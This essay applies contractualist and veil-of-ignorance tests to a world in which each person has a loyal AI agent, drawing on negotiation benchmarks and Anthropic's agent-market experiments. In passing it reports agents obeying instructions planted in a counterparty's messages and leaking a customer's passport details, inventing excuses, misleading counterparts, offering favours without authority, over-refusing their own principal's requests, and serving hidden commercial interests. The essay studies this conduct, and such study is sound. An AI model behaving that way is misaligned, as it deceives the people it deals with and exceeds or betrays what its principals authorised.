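# Would everyone agree to a world where each person has a loyal AI agent? Contractualist and veil-of-ignorance tests

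## What is a world of universally loyal AI agents, and what are the tests?

An AI agent is a software system that takes actions towards a goal with little human supervision, such as filling in forms, sending messages, making calls and paying for things. A chatbot can draft a letter of complaint, but an agent can also send it, read the reply and press for the refund. A loyal agent acts for one person and puts that person's interests ahead of other people's. In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt (2025) regards the spread of AI agents as a question of when, not whether.

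Social contract theories test a rule by asking whether the people who live under it could agree to it. They can therefore be used to ask whether everyone could accept a world in which each person has a loyal AI agent. The agreement is hypothetical. A philosopher imagines people with certain knowledge and motives and asks which rules they would accept. T. M. Scanlon, John Rawls and David Gauthier imagine these people differently, so a rule may pass one philosopher's test and fail another's.

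### Two tenants and one flat

Suppose a landlord, Mrs Pell, advertises a flat on Monday morning. Dana's agent finds the listing within a minute, writes an application and proposes an early move-in date. Omar's agent does much the same a few seconds later. Ruth, who has no agent, sees the listing after work and writes to Mrs Pell herself.

Dana is the principal of her agent, meaning the person it acts for. Mrs Pell is a counterpart because the agent deals with her directly. If she had an agent to sift applications, that agent would be a counterpart too. A third party is anyone other than Dana whom her agent affects, so Mrs Pell, Omar and Ruth are all third parties. Ruth is also an abstainer because she uses no agent but is affected by other people's. One person can hold several of these positions at once, and the positions can change. Omar is the principal of his own agent and a third party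 to Dana's, and next year he may have a room to let.

The vocabulary comes from law, and Kolt takes it from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an authoritative summary of American common law. The *Restatement* defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees to have another act on their behalf and under their control, and the other consents. The analogy is loose on this last point because software does not consent in any ordinary sense. It holds well enough elsewhere that *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) uses nearly the same roles (principal, agent, counterparty) to test language models that negotiate for one person with another.

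### Loyalty, obedience and hidden loyalty

Suppose Dana tells her agent to offer the full rent on a flat, and the agent has information that the flat has stood empty for six weeks. An obedient agent would send the offer, while a loyal one would tell Dana about the vacancy first. Kolt explains that agency law treats obedience and loyalty as separate duties. An agent must follow lawful instructions and stay within its authority, and it must also act loyally for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the job. It must also pass on facts that the principal would want to have.

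Loyalty matters most in situations the instructions don't cover, and these come up quickly. "Get me the flat" doesn't tell the agent how much Dana can afford, or whether she would mind sharing her medical history to win sympathy. The *Restatement* requires an agent to infer reasonably what the principal wants, and the duty of loyalty determines whose interests guide the inference. Without that duty, Kolt points out, a principal would have to write long, burdensome instructions to close every gap.

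An agent can also follow every instruction and still serve someone else. Dana's agent might rank one letting firm's flats above the rest because the firm pays the agent's maker. Dana would see a helpful list and never learn of the payment. Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020) had this hidden loyalty in mind when they defined loyalty in *AI loyalty*. They call an AI system loyal to the degree that its design minimises conflicts of interest, makes the remaining ones transparent, and leads the system to put the user's interests first. They doubt that disclosure alone would be enough, since companies tend to bury such notices in terms that nobody reads, or repeat them until users stop noticing. They would prefer makers to earn money from people's use of an assistant rather than from what the assistant does.

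Agency law has long addressed the same concern. An agent may not take a material benefit for itself from the principal's deals, support the other side, compete with the principal, or use the principal's confidential information for its own or a third party's purposes. Kolt finds that AI agents, which private companies build for profit, do not by default show users the single-minded loyalty that the law expects of human agents. Aguirre and colleagues had hoped that software might do better than a doctor or lawyer because it has no salary or pride to protect. That hope looks weaker now, since by 2025 Kolt could point to limited but growing evidence of AI agents that pursue goals of their own. In a world of universally loyal agents, makers have solved both problems. That is a generous assumption, but it isolates the moral question of how other people are affected when agents put their users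 first.

Agents can also fail their principals by mistake. Li and Shi built test conversations in which one language model acts for a principal while another plays a counterparty who probes and applies pressure. In one example, a woman selling a car will accept no less than $12,000 and wants to keep that figure private. The agent fails if it reveals the figure, accepts $11,500 when the buyer threatens to leave, or weakens her position by remarking that she seems keen to sell. Li and Shi also counted refusals of the principal's own reasonable requests as failures. Of the thirteen models they tested, nine failed in at most 19.5 per cent of cases and three in more than half, mostly through such refusals. The counterparties were models rather than people, and newer models have since overtaken several of those tested.

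Firmness towards a counterpart may also make an agent less honest. Li and Shi cite a report by Anthropic that training in business skills and in resistance to hostile agents had contributed to dishonest behaviour in its model Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic dropped that training for Opus 4.8, which was more honest but easier to scam and worse at negotiating. This is one company's account of one change, and it does not show that firmness and honesty must conflict.

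### Four candidate rules

The definition from Aguirre and colleagues deals mainly with conflicts between a user and a company. Conflicts between a user and everyone else are harder, and Aguirre and colleagues illustrate them with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A man has scheduled dinner with the secretary-general on the evening of his twentieth wedding anniversary, and his assistant solves the problem by delaying the secretary-general's plane. They report that Russell's remedy is an AI that follows consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best results overall. They instead propose an assistant that reflects its user's values and manners, including the weight the user gives to other people, with a required minimum weight and some hard limits. They concede that bad actors would still use such assistants for their own ends.

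Four general rules cover the main options. The most permissive is unrestricted loyalty, under which each agent is limited only by existing law and gives other people's interests weight only so far as its user cares about them. Dana's agent could not forge a reference, because the law already forbids that, but it could book every viewing slot so that no rival sees the flat, if no law prohibited it. Even the legal limit is unclear in some cases. Aguirre and colleagues imagine a passenger on the way to hospital who tells a self-driving car to go five miles an hour over the speed limit and accepts responsibility for the offence.

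Under bounded loyalty, each agent still favours its principal, but fixed protections for third parties hold whatever the principal wants. These might include a limit of one viewing slot per applicant and a ban on misleading Mrs Pell in ways that fall short of fraud. A considerate Dana would perhaps tell her agent to do this anyway, so the protections matter when the principal is inconsiderate. Aguirre and colleagues propose a required minimum weight, which is one way to write such protections.

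Under a rule of impartial agents, each agent would give everyone's interests equal weight. If Omar's lease ends on Friday and Dana's runs for two more months, Dana's own agent might withdraw her application. This rule is the closest to Russell's remedy. The last candidate is to have no agents, so people would act for themselves or hire human help. Those who can pay for a lawyer or a relocation firm would still have an advocate.

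### Three ways to test a rule

Scanlon, Rawls and Gauthier all ask about general rules rather than single acts. To decide whether Dana's agent wronged Ruth that Monday by applying within a minute, each would first ask how people would fare under a rule that lets every agent do so, compared with alternative rules. One fast application may not noticeably harm anyone, but a rule that permits millions of them changes how people find somewhere to live.

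Under Scanlon's test, a rule is acceptable only if no one could reasonably reject it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, the people applying the test know their own circumstances. They have their own interests but also want, for its own sake, to be able to justify their conduct to one another. People can object only on their own behalf, and a rule fails if someone has a stronger objection to it than anyone has to some alternative. So the question is whether Dana could defend the rule to Ruth, given what Ruth would lose under it and what Dana would lose under a different one.

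In Rawls's original position, an imagined situation, people choose principles from behind a veil of ignorance. There, "no one knows his place in society", his class, his status or his share of natural talents, Rawls writes in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). The parties seek their own good, but because each might turn out to be anyone, each has reason to care how everyone fares. Someone choosing a rule for agents would not know whether they will be Dana, Omar, Ruth or Mrs Pell. Rawls meant the device for choosing the general framework of a society, so it applies to a rule about software only if agents become part of that framework.

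Gauthier's bargainers know exactly who they are, and they bargain for their own advantage. In *Morals by agreement* (first published in 1986), Gauthier (1992) argues that morality is a rational constraint on the pursuit of one's own interest. He starts from the point that in many situations, everyone ends up worse off than they could have been when each person directly pursues their own best result. People who care nothing for one another therefore have a reason to accept shared limits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this approach contractarianism to distinguish it from Scanlon's contractualism, because a contractarian wants to justify himself to others only to get them to do what serves his interests.

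The tests differ most clearly in how they treat Ruth. In Scanlon's test, she speaks for herself, and the others want to be able to answer her objections. Behind Rawls's veil, nobody knows whether they are Ruth, so everyone has to allow for the chance of being her. In Gauthier's bargaining, she speaks for herself, but the others have reason to make terms with her only to the extent that they gain from her cooperation.

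### How near is such a world?

Some consumer agents already do this kind of work. In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that uses a web browser to order groceries, reserve tables and book flights. Li and Shi list several products that go further and talk to other people on a customer's behalf. Pine AI's agent disputes bills by phone, cancels subscriptions and pursues complaints. Google's "Ask for Me" calls small businesses to ask about prices and availability. Voice agents in Alibaba's Qwen app and Honor's phone assistant, YOYO, call restaurants and make appointments. Li works at Pine AI, so the list comes partly from a vendor, and it relies on the companies' own product descriptions. It is good evidence that such agents are on sale, but it does not show how many people rely on them or how often they get a better deal than the customer would have got alone.

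The British research funder ARIA is putting nearly £50m of public money into this larger vision through *Scaling Trust*, a programme that aims to let AI agents coordinate, negotiate and verify on people's behalf. The programme's thesis, *Scaling Trust* (second version, February 2026), describes agents as "our faithful representatives" and envisions many agents, each with its user's private information and its own objectives, instead of a single all-knowing AI. ARIA says this future needs agents that match their users' preferences, are capable enough for the task, and can deal securely with others whose goals compete with theirs. It funds work on the third requirement and leaves the other two to industry, so it assumes much of the faithfulness it describes. In one example, which ARIA credits to the writer Seb Krier, a delivery vehicle's agent pays a pollution fee to the agents of the residents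 whose street it enters. The example doesn't provide for residents who have no agent to collect the fee.

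## What burdens do other people's agents impose, and on whom?

Most of the burdens other people's agents impose are harder to see than a delivery vehicle's fumes. When Dana's agent does its job well, Mrs Pell may receive less rent, Omar may need a better agent of his own, and Ruth may never get a viewing. All three tests depend on who bears which of these burdens.

### The counterpart who gets a worse deal

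Suppose Mrs Pell would let the flat for as little as £900 a month and Dana would pay up to £1,000. These limits are their reservation values, the worst terms each would accept rather than walk away. Any rent between them leaves both women better off than no deal, so they are bargaining over the £100 difference. If Dana would have settled at £960 on her own and her agent gets the flat for £920, Dana gains £40 a month and Mrs Pell loses £40, though nobody has lied and Mrs Pell still has a tenant.

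An agent can lose its principal the whole gain from a negotiation by revealing the principal's limit in one sentence. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) tested agents on SovereignNegotiation-Bench, where they haggle for a simulated person over refunds, medical bills, deposits and second-hand sales. The other side is a program with fixed rules, so any change in the result comes from what the agent did. One simple agent, which followed rules and used no language model, shared useful evidence such as receipts, kept its principal's limit private, and appealed when told that an offer was final. It won an average of 0.70 on a scale where 0 is a deal at the principal's limit and 1 is the best result a faithful agent could get. When Liu added one sentence stating the limit and changed nothing else, the agent's score fell to 0.00.

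That is a worst case, because the program always exploits a limit it learns, while today's language models often fail to. But it shows how much a counterpart can lose. If Mrs Pell mentions her £900 limit in passing at the end of a long day, a loyal agent that works like Liu's program will hold her to it.

Honest counterparts can also lose when an agent is suspicious of them. Li and Shi wrote standing instructions to make agents more loyal, which tell the agent to treat the other side as a stranger whose credentials and claims of urgency are negotiating tactics. This is sensible protection against a swindler, but if Mrs Pell really needs an answer by Friday, an agent with these instructions would discount what she says.

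Some agents also make things up. In a market experiment that Anthropic ran with its Claude models, an agent arranging a day out with a colleague's dog blamed its late reply on moving into a new home. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) attributes such inventions to the model playing a human online. Nobody was hurt, but a landlord who relied on a story from an applicant's agent would have more at stake.

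Researchers have measured these burdens much less than they have measured disloyalty. Li and Shi count only failures towards the principal, except in some tests that require the agent to protect an outsider's confidence, for example by not naming the other witnesses to an incident. Liu designed a check for false claims to the counterparty but left it out of the reported results. An agent could therefore score well on either benchmark and still treat Mrs Pell badly.

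### The person with a weaker agent, or none

The best direct evidence on unequal agents comes from the same Anthropic experiment. In December 2025, the company ran a week-long market for 69 volunteers from its San Francisco staff. Claude interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what price. Each volunteer's agent then had $100 to spend, and posted listings, haggled and closed deals without consulting them.

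Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. People exchanged real goods based on the results of one all-Opus market, where agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

The stronger model got better terms. Anthropic estimates that people completed about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku. Among the 161 items that sold in at least two of the markets, it found that an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item on average, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12, so each gap was about a fifth of the price of a typical item. One broken folding bike went from the same seller to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did.

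Anthropic assigned the models at random, but the agents chose which deals to make, so the estimated price gaps may be too large if Opus found better opportunities. Opus also seemed about seven percentage points more likely to sell any given item, but that difference was not statistically significant. The extra deals are harder to interpret than the prices. When a bike sells for a few dollars more, the seller gains what the buyer loses, while an extra deal may leave both sides better off or may take a sale from someone else.

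The losers apparently did not notice. Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the ratings averaged 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Anthropic also showed people their results from all four markets and asked them to rank the bundles, without saying how the markets differed. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus bundle and 11 their Haiku bundle, a split that chance could easily produce. A sample this small could miss a modest difference in satisfaction, and someone might reasonably prefer a bundle that cost a little more but included the snowboard. Still, people could have compared the prices and showed little sign of minding them, so anyone relying on complaints to detect this harm would probably miss it.

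A second, more controlled market produced similar results. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, chatted briefly with Claude about their tastes, and sent an agent to trade for something they would like. Each participant also ranked ten books, and the agent's ranking agreed with its principal's on 61 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. The agents traded well, and Anthropic attributes most of the market's shortfall to what they didn't know about their principals. Anthropic then re-ran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the choice of model affected how agents fared in negotiation more than the instructions did.

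In the earlier market, too, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on the chance of a sale or on the price, once Anthropic allowed for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers set. Anthropic notes that Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) also found that larger models negotiate better, but that Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) found that people's instructions and demographic characteristics do affect how their agents perform.

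Every trader in both markets was an agent acting for an employee of the company that makes the agents. Neither market included anyone like Ruth, who bargains for herself against other people's agents. She is plausibly at a disadvantage, but its size is unknown.

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) separates three ways in which people can be unequal in their agents: availability (whether a person has an agent at all), quality (how good it is), and quantity (how many the person can use). A rule that gives everyone a loyal agent removes only the first inequality. Ruth's agent might run on Haiku while most others run on Opus, and a letting company could use a thousand agents against her one.

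Ruth can't easily stay out of it, either. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect that, on the current course, a vast economy of AI agents will arise without anyone planning it, with few barriers between it and the ordinary economy. They name worse inequality among the risks. If agents fill the viewing slots, Ruth has nowhere else to look for a flat.

### The principal whose agent gives way

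When an agent fails, the burden can shift back to its own principal. Liu tested 17 openly downloadable language models on 1,435 scenarios, which repeated the same situations under different kinds of pressure. A model succeeded only if it reached the right outcome, which was sometimes to walk away, without accepting terms below the principal's limit, exceeding its authority or revealing secrets. Success rates ranged from 6 to 75 per cent. A simple rule-based agent succeeded in 92 per cent of scenarios, although Liu wrote it with some knowledge of how they were built.

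A signed deal was poor evidence that an agent had been loyal, since 48 per cent of agreements involved at least one breach. Most models revealed their principal's limit more often than they broke it. In one scenario, an agent seeking a refund from an internet provider asked for $165 but said it would accept $145, and it received $145.

Pressure from invented deadlines and legal limits barely changed the success rate. Instructions planted in the counterparty's messages cut it by 12 percentage points, compared with the same situations under a cooperative counterparty. In one case, a fake compliance notice told AI agents to confirm a customer's passport number and address, and the agent supplied both. Institutions cut success by 9 points when they claimed that their offer was final and that no appeal existed, although one did.

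Liu left out the strongest commercial models and human counterparts, and ran the models with their step-by-step reasoning switched off or set low. The rates are therefore weak evidence about the best agents on sale now. They are better evidence about the cheap ones that people with little money might use. A buyer can't judge those by size, since the largest model Liu tested succeeded 38 per cent of the time and one about a tenth as large succeeded 62 per cent.

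It is hard to make an agent firmer without making it less useful. Li and Shi tried instructions and further training, and each time a model that revealed less also refused more, or the reverse. In 9 of 12 test conversations, agents given their loyalty instructions mistook their own principal for the adversary and refused to draft the principal's self-review. Labelling each message with its author cut the number to 3. When Liu tried the same instructions on one model, the model breached fewer duties but closed deals in only 26 per cent of scenarios, down from 59 per cent, and losing deals also harms the principal.

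### The people whose time agents take

Other people's agents burden some people before any bargaining starts. Li and Shi mention 11x.ai, whose software contacts potential customers on behalf of sales staff, and describe agents that screen such messages for recipients. The sender now spends almost nothing on each message, but a recipient without a screening agent takes as long to read each one as before.

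The same shift can happen with calls that the recipient welcomes. Dana might ring three garages about a repair, while her agent could ring thirty. If all the town's drivers did this, each garage would answer ten times as many calls for the same number of repairs. Each call takes perhaps two minutes, and a later section discusses whether millions of such minutes add up to an objection.

Shared queues concentrate the cost. Imagine a complaints office that can handle 100 cases a week and receives 90. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, where cases arrive at random and one team handles them in turn, the average time from arrival to decision is

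$$T = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda},$$

where μ is the number of cases the office can handle in a week and λ is the number that arrive. With 90 arrivals, T is a tenth of a week, or half a working day. With 99, it is a full week. A 10 per cent rise in complaints has made everyone wait ten times as long, and beyond 100 a week the backlog grows without limit. The people who wait include Ruth, whose complaint about damp might be the most serious in the pile.

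Real offices can hire staff, triage urgent cases or use AI themselves, so the model illustrates the danger and is not a forecast. Loyal agents would add to the load even if they behaved perfectly. Liu found that models appealed in 56 per cent of the cases where an institution stonewalled them. The benchmark treats this as diligence, and for the principal it is. A higher rate would be better for principals but would also give someone more appeals to handle.

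Reports that AI has flooded a court, a complaints system or a recruiter's inbox often fail to separate three numbers: how many filings arrived, how many were written with AI, and how many failed. The total is the easiest to get, but a new law, a recession or a lower fee can also raise it. The number written with AI is harder to get, because applicants may not disclose it and software that detects machine-written text makes mistakes. The number that failed matters most, because a valid claim from someone who would otherwise have given up is a benefit of agents, even though it lengthens the queue. Without the second and third numbers, claims that agents caused the flood, or that the flood was junk, are unproven. Anthropic's markets and Liu's tests contain no queue, so they lend some support to the mechanism but none to any estimate of its size.

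A harmed person may also struggle to find anyone responsible. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, expects agents to negotiate prices and decide which applications reach a shortlist, mostly without a person seeing the exchange. Ruth might miss a shortlist because of how hundreds of agents dealt with one another, even if no single agent wronged her. Baronchelli asks whether someone like her could reach anybody with the authority to put it right. He thinks the most likely outcome is a few platforms that each govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between platforms.

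### Everyone, when agents only keep people in place

Even people with good agents can end up worse off. Suppose Dana and Omar are the only applicants for the flat, and getting it is worth £100 to each of them. Without agents, each has an even chance. An agent costs £10 and raises its user's chance to 80 per cent against a rival who has none. If both have agents, their chances are even again. The table gives each person's average result after paying for any agent.

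| | Omar uses no agent | Omar uses an agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Dana uses no agent** | Dana £50, Omar £50 | Dana £20, Omar £70 |
| **Dana uses an agent** | Dana £70, Omar £20 | Dana £40, Omar £40 |

Dana does better with an agent whatever Omar does. If he has none, she gets £70 instead of £50, and if he has one, she gets £40 instead of £20. The same is true for Omar, so both buy agents and end up with £40 each, when they could have had £50 each without them. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to do without agents would need enforcing, because either of them could gain £20 by breaking it. Someone who can't afford the £10 for an agent gets only £20 when the other person has one.

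The result depends on how much of the agent's benefit comes at a rival's expense. Let V be the value of the flat, d the increase in a user's chance of getting it against a rival without an agent (0.3 in the table), c the cost of the agent, and s any benefit that doesn't come at a rival's expense, such as hours saved. Each person wants an agent whenever dV + s is greater than c, but when both have one, each is better off than before only if s is greater than c. In the table s is zero. If the agent also saved Dana and Omar £15 worth of time each, both would end up with £55, and nobody would have reason to regret the change.

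The size of this burden depends on how much of an agent's value is positional, meaning that it comes from getting ahead of other people. The evidence so far doesn't separate positional value from the rest. In Project Deal, 46 per cent of participants said they would pay for a similar service, but their answers can't show whether they wanted to save effort or feared facing other people's agents alone. A market in unwanted snowboards probably creates much shared benefit, since it matches owners with people who want their things. A contest for one flat creates much less, because the agents don't add to the supply of flats.

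### Companies and states have agents too

Everyone in the table has equal power. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, argues that giving each individual a representative would not protect people against companies and states, which can also use AI and which start with more money, more information and the power to set the terms. A letting company could pay for better agents than its tenants and run more of them, and it would still write the lease. A state could write the law the agents must obey.

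An advocate has some force against an institution when there is a rule to appeal to. In 13 of the 18 areas that Liu's scenarios cover, the agent faces an institution, such as an insurer, hospital or landlord. The rule-based agent did well there largely because a receipt or an appeal made the other side improve its offer. Without a refund policy or an appeal route, the same agent could only have tried persuasion. Kulveit's conclusion is therefore strongest where the institution also controls the rules, and weaker where a court or regulator can enforce them against it.

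Agents might also help people to act together. Tomašev and colleagues list unprecedented coordination as one of the opportunities of an agent economy, and a thousand tenants' agents could in principle negotiate one lease with one landlord. But loyalty to individuals makes this harder. If the landlord secretly offers Dana £50 off to leave the group, an agent that puts Dana first has a reason to accept, which would weaken the group. Tenants' associations have always had this problem, and with unrestricted loyalty, every member's agent would have a reason to accept such an offer.

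### People who gain an advocate for the first time

People who now have nobody to act for them have the most to gain. A wealthy patient can hand a disputed hospital bill to a lawyer. Someone who works long shifts, reads the language poorly or dreads confrontation may just pay. An agent that sends the receipt, keeps the patient's limit private and asks for an appeal would give that person some of the help a lawyer gives the wealthy patient. Ruth would have benefited in the same way if her agent had watched the listings while she was at work.

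Project Deal offers a small hint that agents could narrow some differences between people. One participant, Mark, told Claude that he wanted his colleagues to think of him as nice and not as a haggler, while another, Brian, asked for hard bargaining and low opening offers. Aggressive instructions brought no significant advantage, so Mark may have lost little by being gentle. He might have lost more in face-to-face bargaining, although the experiment did not compare the two. If the finding held elsewhere, shyness would put people at less of a disadvantage than it does now, but the model they could afford would matter more.

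Agents also change who carries the burdens when they represent people who had no advocate before. An insurer that loses a valid dispute to a patient's agent bears a burden in the narrow sense that it loses money, but it was keeping that money only because patients gave up. A rule that banned agents would place a real burden on the patient and a much smaller one on people who could pay for lawyers.

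## Could someone reasonably reject a rule that gives everyone a loyal agent?

The patient who gains an advocate and the tenant who never gets a viewing have opposite interests in the rules for loyal agents. Scanlon's contractualism offers a way to decide between them. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he holds that an act is wrong if any set of rules for behaviour that "no one could reasonably reject" would forbid it. He has in mind an agreement among everyone, in which people know the relevant facts and nobody pressures them to accept.

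These conditions rule out some easy defences of loyal agents. Anthropic's volunteers rated their deals as fair without noticing that a weaker model had cost them money, so their contentment is not informed agreement. Ruth might put up with any rule if every landlord in town dealt only with agents, but she would have no real choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, what matters is whether someone could reasonably reject a principle, so a rule can fail even if nobody has complained about it.

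### Comparing objections one person at a time

Suppose a narrow rule lets an applicant's agent book as many viewing slots as it can. Mrs Pell offers six, and Dana's agent takes them all. To test the rule, we list the positions it creates: the applicant with the fastest agent, the applicants who find no slot left, and the landlord. We then find the strongest objection that someone in each position has to the rule, do the same for each alternative, such as a limit of one slot per applicant, and compare the objections.

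If agents can take every slot, Ruth can object that she has no chance of seeing the flat, and Mrs Pell can object that she meets only one applicant. Under the one-slot limit, Dana can object that she has to compete with five other people. Ruth's objection seems stronger, since anyone looking for a home can expect some competition. If it is, she can reasonably reject the rule that lets agents take every slot.

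In symbols, let $c_i(r)$ be the strength of the strongest objection that a person in position $i$ has to rule $r$. The rule fails if there is an alternative $r'$ for which

$$\max_i c_i(r) > \max_i c_i(r').$$

Scanlon's formula is less exact in practice than it looks. He provides no scale for objections, so somebody has to judge which of two is stronger. The formula also doesn't take into account how many people share an objection, which a later section discusses. The result depends on which alternatives are considered, because a poor rule can survive if nobody has thought of a better one.

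*A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme, 2026) summarises Scanlon's limits on which objections count. They must be personal, individual and generic. A personal objection concerns the interests of people whom the rule affects. *In Praise of Lumpen Humanity* (Munoz-Dardé, 2019) explains that this excludes direct appeals to impersonal values such as natural beauty. Someone who regards haggling as a fine old custom can't object merely because agents would end it, but a market trader who would miss the company could object. An individual objection concerns the rule's effect on one person, rather than on total welfare.

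A generic objection is one that anyone in the same position would have. Mark, the volunteer who wanted his colleagues to think him nice, may not have minded a poor price. But sellers usually have reason to want a good one, so a seller can still object to a rule that lets agents exploit sellers. The strength of the objection depends partly on how we describe the position. "Landlord" covers both Mrs Pell, who may live on the rent from one flat, and a company with four thousand flats. Hard bargaining is a slight burden for the company but could be a serious one for her.

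### Can anyone object to a way of reasoning?

Unrestricted loyalty permits an agent to leave other people out of its reasoning, but doesn't tell it to do anything in particular. On Scanlon's view, people could still object to this permission, and not only to the acts that result, because we must also ask what it would mean for them if others were permitted, or required, to reason in a certain way. Darwall, in *Contractualism, Root and Branch*, quotes him as writing that a person could reasonably reject "a form of argument that gave his well-being no weight".

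That remark defeats unrestricted loyalty only if the argument for the rule ignores other people. Dana can buy the last loaf in a shop without considering who else might want it. A rule that allows this is easy to justify to the next customer, who has the same freedom and can buy bread elsewhere. Similarly, a defender of unrestricted loyalty could let agents ignore Ruth but take her into account when justifying the rule, much as lawyers defend one-sided advocacy, which the next section explains.

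Scanlon's discussion of friendship provides a better argument against unrestricted loyalty. He imagines a friend who would steal a stranger's kidney for you if you needed one. He thinks you would find this unnerving, because it would show that only affection keeps the friend from taking yours. Unrestricted loyalty protects Dana in the same way. Her agent looks after her because it works for her, and if it worked for Omar, it would use any lawful trick against her. Dana will often be on the other side of someone else's agent, so she also has a reason to object.

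### Objections to the four rules

The table gives the main objection that a person in each position has to each candidate rule.

| Position | Unrestricted loyalty | Bounded loyalty | Impartial agents | No agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | Other people's agents may use any lawful trick on her | She gives up whatever such tricks would have won her | Her own agent may act against her | She does the work herself or pays for help |
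| Counterpart | Agents may mislead her and exploit any slip | She still faces a tireless bargainer | Slight, since her interests count equally | Slight, since she deals with people as before |
| Abstainer | Agents may shut her out completely | Faster rivals still have an advantage | Agents have to guess at her needs | None, since she already acts for herself |
| Person who cannot afford human help | Her cheap agent faces better ones that have no limits | Her cheap agent faces better ones that have limits | Richer people have loyal lawyers and she has a neutral machine | Richer people have advocates and she has none |

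The principal objects to an impartial agent partly because of the money they would lose. They also object because people may pursue their own interests within limits, and an agent that pursues everyone's interests equally can't help them do so.

 

Dana would also have to be careful what she told it. If the agent knew that she could pay £1,000, it might use that figure to find a rent as good for Mrs Pell as for Dana. Hidden loyalty is a related problem. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) counts a platform's secret instruction to a shopping agent to favour certain sellers as a harm to the user under agency law. An openly impartial agent would deceive nobody, but Dana would still have no assistant of her own.

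She would also lose some control. Scanlon holds that people have reason to want what happens to them to depend on their own choices. If Dana's agent withdraws her application because Omar needs the flat more, it makes a choice she might have wanted to make herself, even if she would have chosen the same thing.

Recent tests of office agents support the counterpart's objection to unrestricted loyalty. In *Trilemma* (2026), one agent led others to believe that its principal, Alice, was unavailable at 4pm, although she could have moved her commitment. In 31 of 180 cases, an agent offered the other side a favour, such as a review or a handover, without permission from the employee who would have to honour it. Claude Opus 5 did this in 11 of 20 cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. The offers influenced the other agent in only one run, but outside a test they could wrong both sides, since Mrs Pell might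 rely on a promise that Dana never made.

Ruth's objection as an abstainer depends partly on why she has no agent. In an example from Scanlon, city officials who must move hazardous waste put up barriers and warn everyone to stay indoors. One resident ignores the warnings out of curiosity and damages her lungs. Scanlon thinks she must bear this burden because the officials did enough to let her avoid the harm, and people have reason to want such outcomes to depend on their choices. He doesn't think she forfeited her rights by being reckless.

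If Ruth turned down a good, free agent, a similar argument would weaken her objection. But staying indoors for a day is a small burden, while an agent may need access to her messages, bank account and medical history. If she refuses for that reason, she hasn't had an easy way to avoid the harm. Her objection would be stronger still if the only agent she could get was a poor one.

The person who can't afford human help, such as the patient with the disputed hospital bill, has the strongest objection to a rule that allows no agents. She can also object to a rule that allows only impartial agents. That rule restricts software but not lawyers, so a richer patient keeps a loyal advocate, while the poorer patient has an agent that gives the hospital's interests as much weight as hers.

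### A provisional ranking

Bounded loyalty seems to face the weakest objections. Compared with unrestricted loyalty, it takes from a principal only what she could have gained by mistreating others, and it protects her from the same mistreatment. Compared with having no agents, it makes things harder for some of the people who deal with them, but it gives an advocate to people who have none. That benefit assumes that cheap agents are competent, and an agent as bad as the worst Liu tested would do little for a patient.

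The weakest step is ranking bounded loyalty above impartial agents. Suppose Omar and another renter want the same flat, but Omar's lease ends on Friday and he has nowhere else to go. Under bounded loyalty, the other renter's agent may press on and win her the flat. Under the impartial rule, she would only have to keep looking. In this case, Omar's objection to bounded loyalty is clearly stronger than her objection to the impartial rule.

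A defender of bounded loyalty can reply by strengthening the protections. Scanlon argues for a Rescue Principle, which requires people to prevent something very bad from happening to someone if they can do so with a slight or moderate sacrifice. If the protections included this principle, Dana's agent would have to give way to Omar when it knew of his situation. The two rules would then differ mainly in cases where people's needs are more similar. In those cases, Dana's interest in having her own assistant seems to outweigh the objection of a rival who loses a flat he merely preferred.

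Impartial agents probably come second, since they would still pursue valid claims and would not mislead anyone for their users' benefit. It is unclear whether unrestricted loyalty or a ban comes third. Unrestricted loyalty leaves a poor person with a weak agent among ruthless ones, while a ban leaves her with no agent. Which is worse depends on how well cheap agents work against expensive ones, and nobody has measured that outside small experiments.

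### Partiality without a life to protect

Scanlon doesn't regard partiality as a moral failing. In *Value and Friendship*, Thomas Hurka quotes him as saying that a person who values friendship has reasons "to be loyal, to be concerned with her friends' interests", and to spend time with them. These reasons take priority over promoting friendship in general. In a 1999 review of Scanlon's book in the *London Review of Books*, Thomas Nagel repeats Scanlon's point that betraying one friend to make several new ones would not show an appreciation of friendship.

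People who always had to be impartial would also lose much of what makes their lives their own. Nagel considers a rule that requires well-off people to give without limit to those who are much worse off. He suggests that the well-off could perhaps reasonably reject it, even while millions starve, because it would rule out artistic, romantic, intellectual and other pursuits. He is not sure that Scanlon would agree.

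Scanlon claims that morality already leaves room for friendship, so the two don't compete. Purdy (2023), in *A Critique of Scanlon's Contractualism*, argues that he fails to show this, and that a contractualist may not be able to be a good friend. Her criticism matters less for AI agents, because Dana can get good service from an agent that wouldn't break a rule for her, even if she may want a friend who would.

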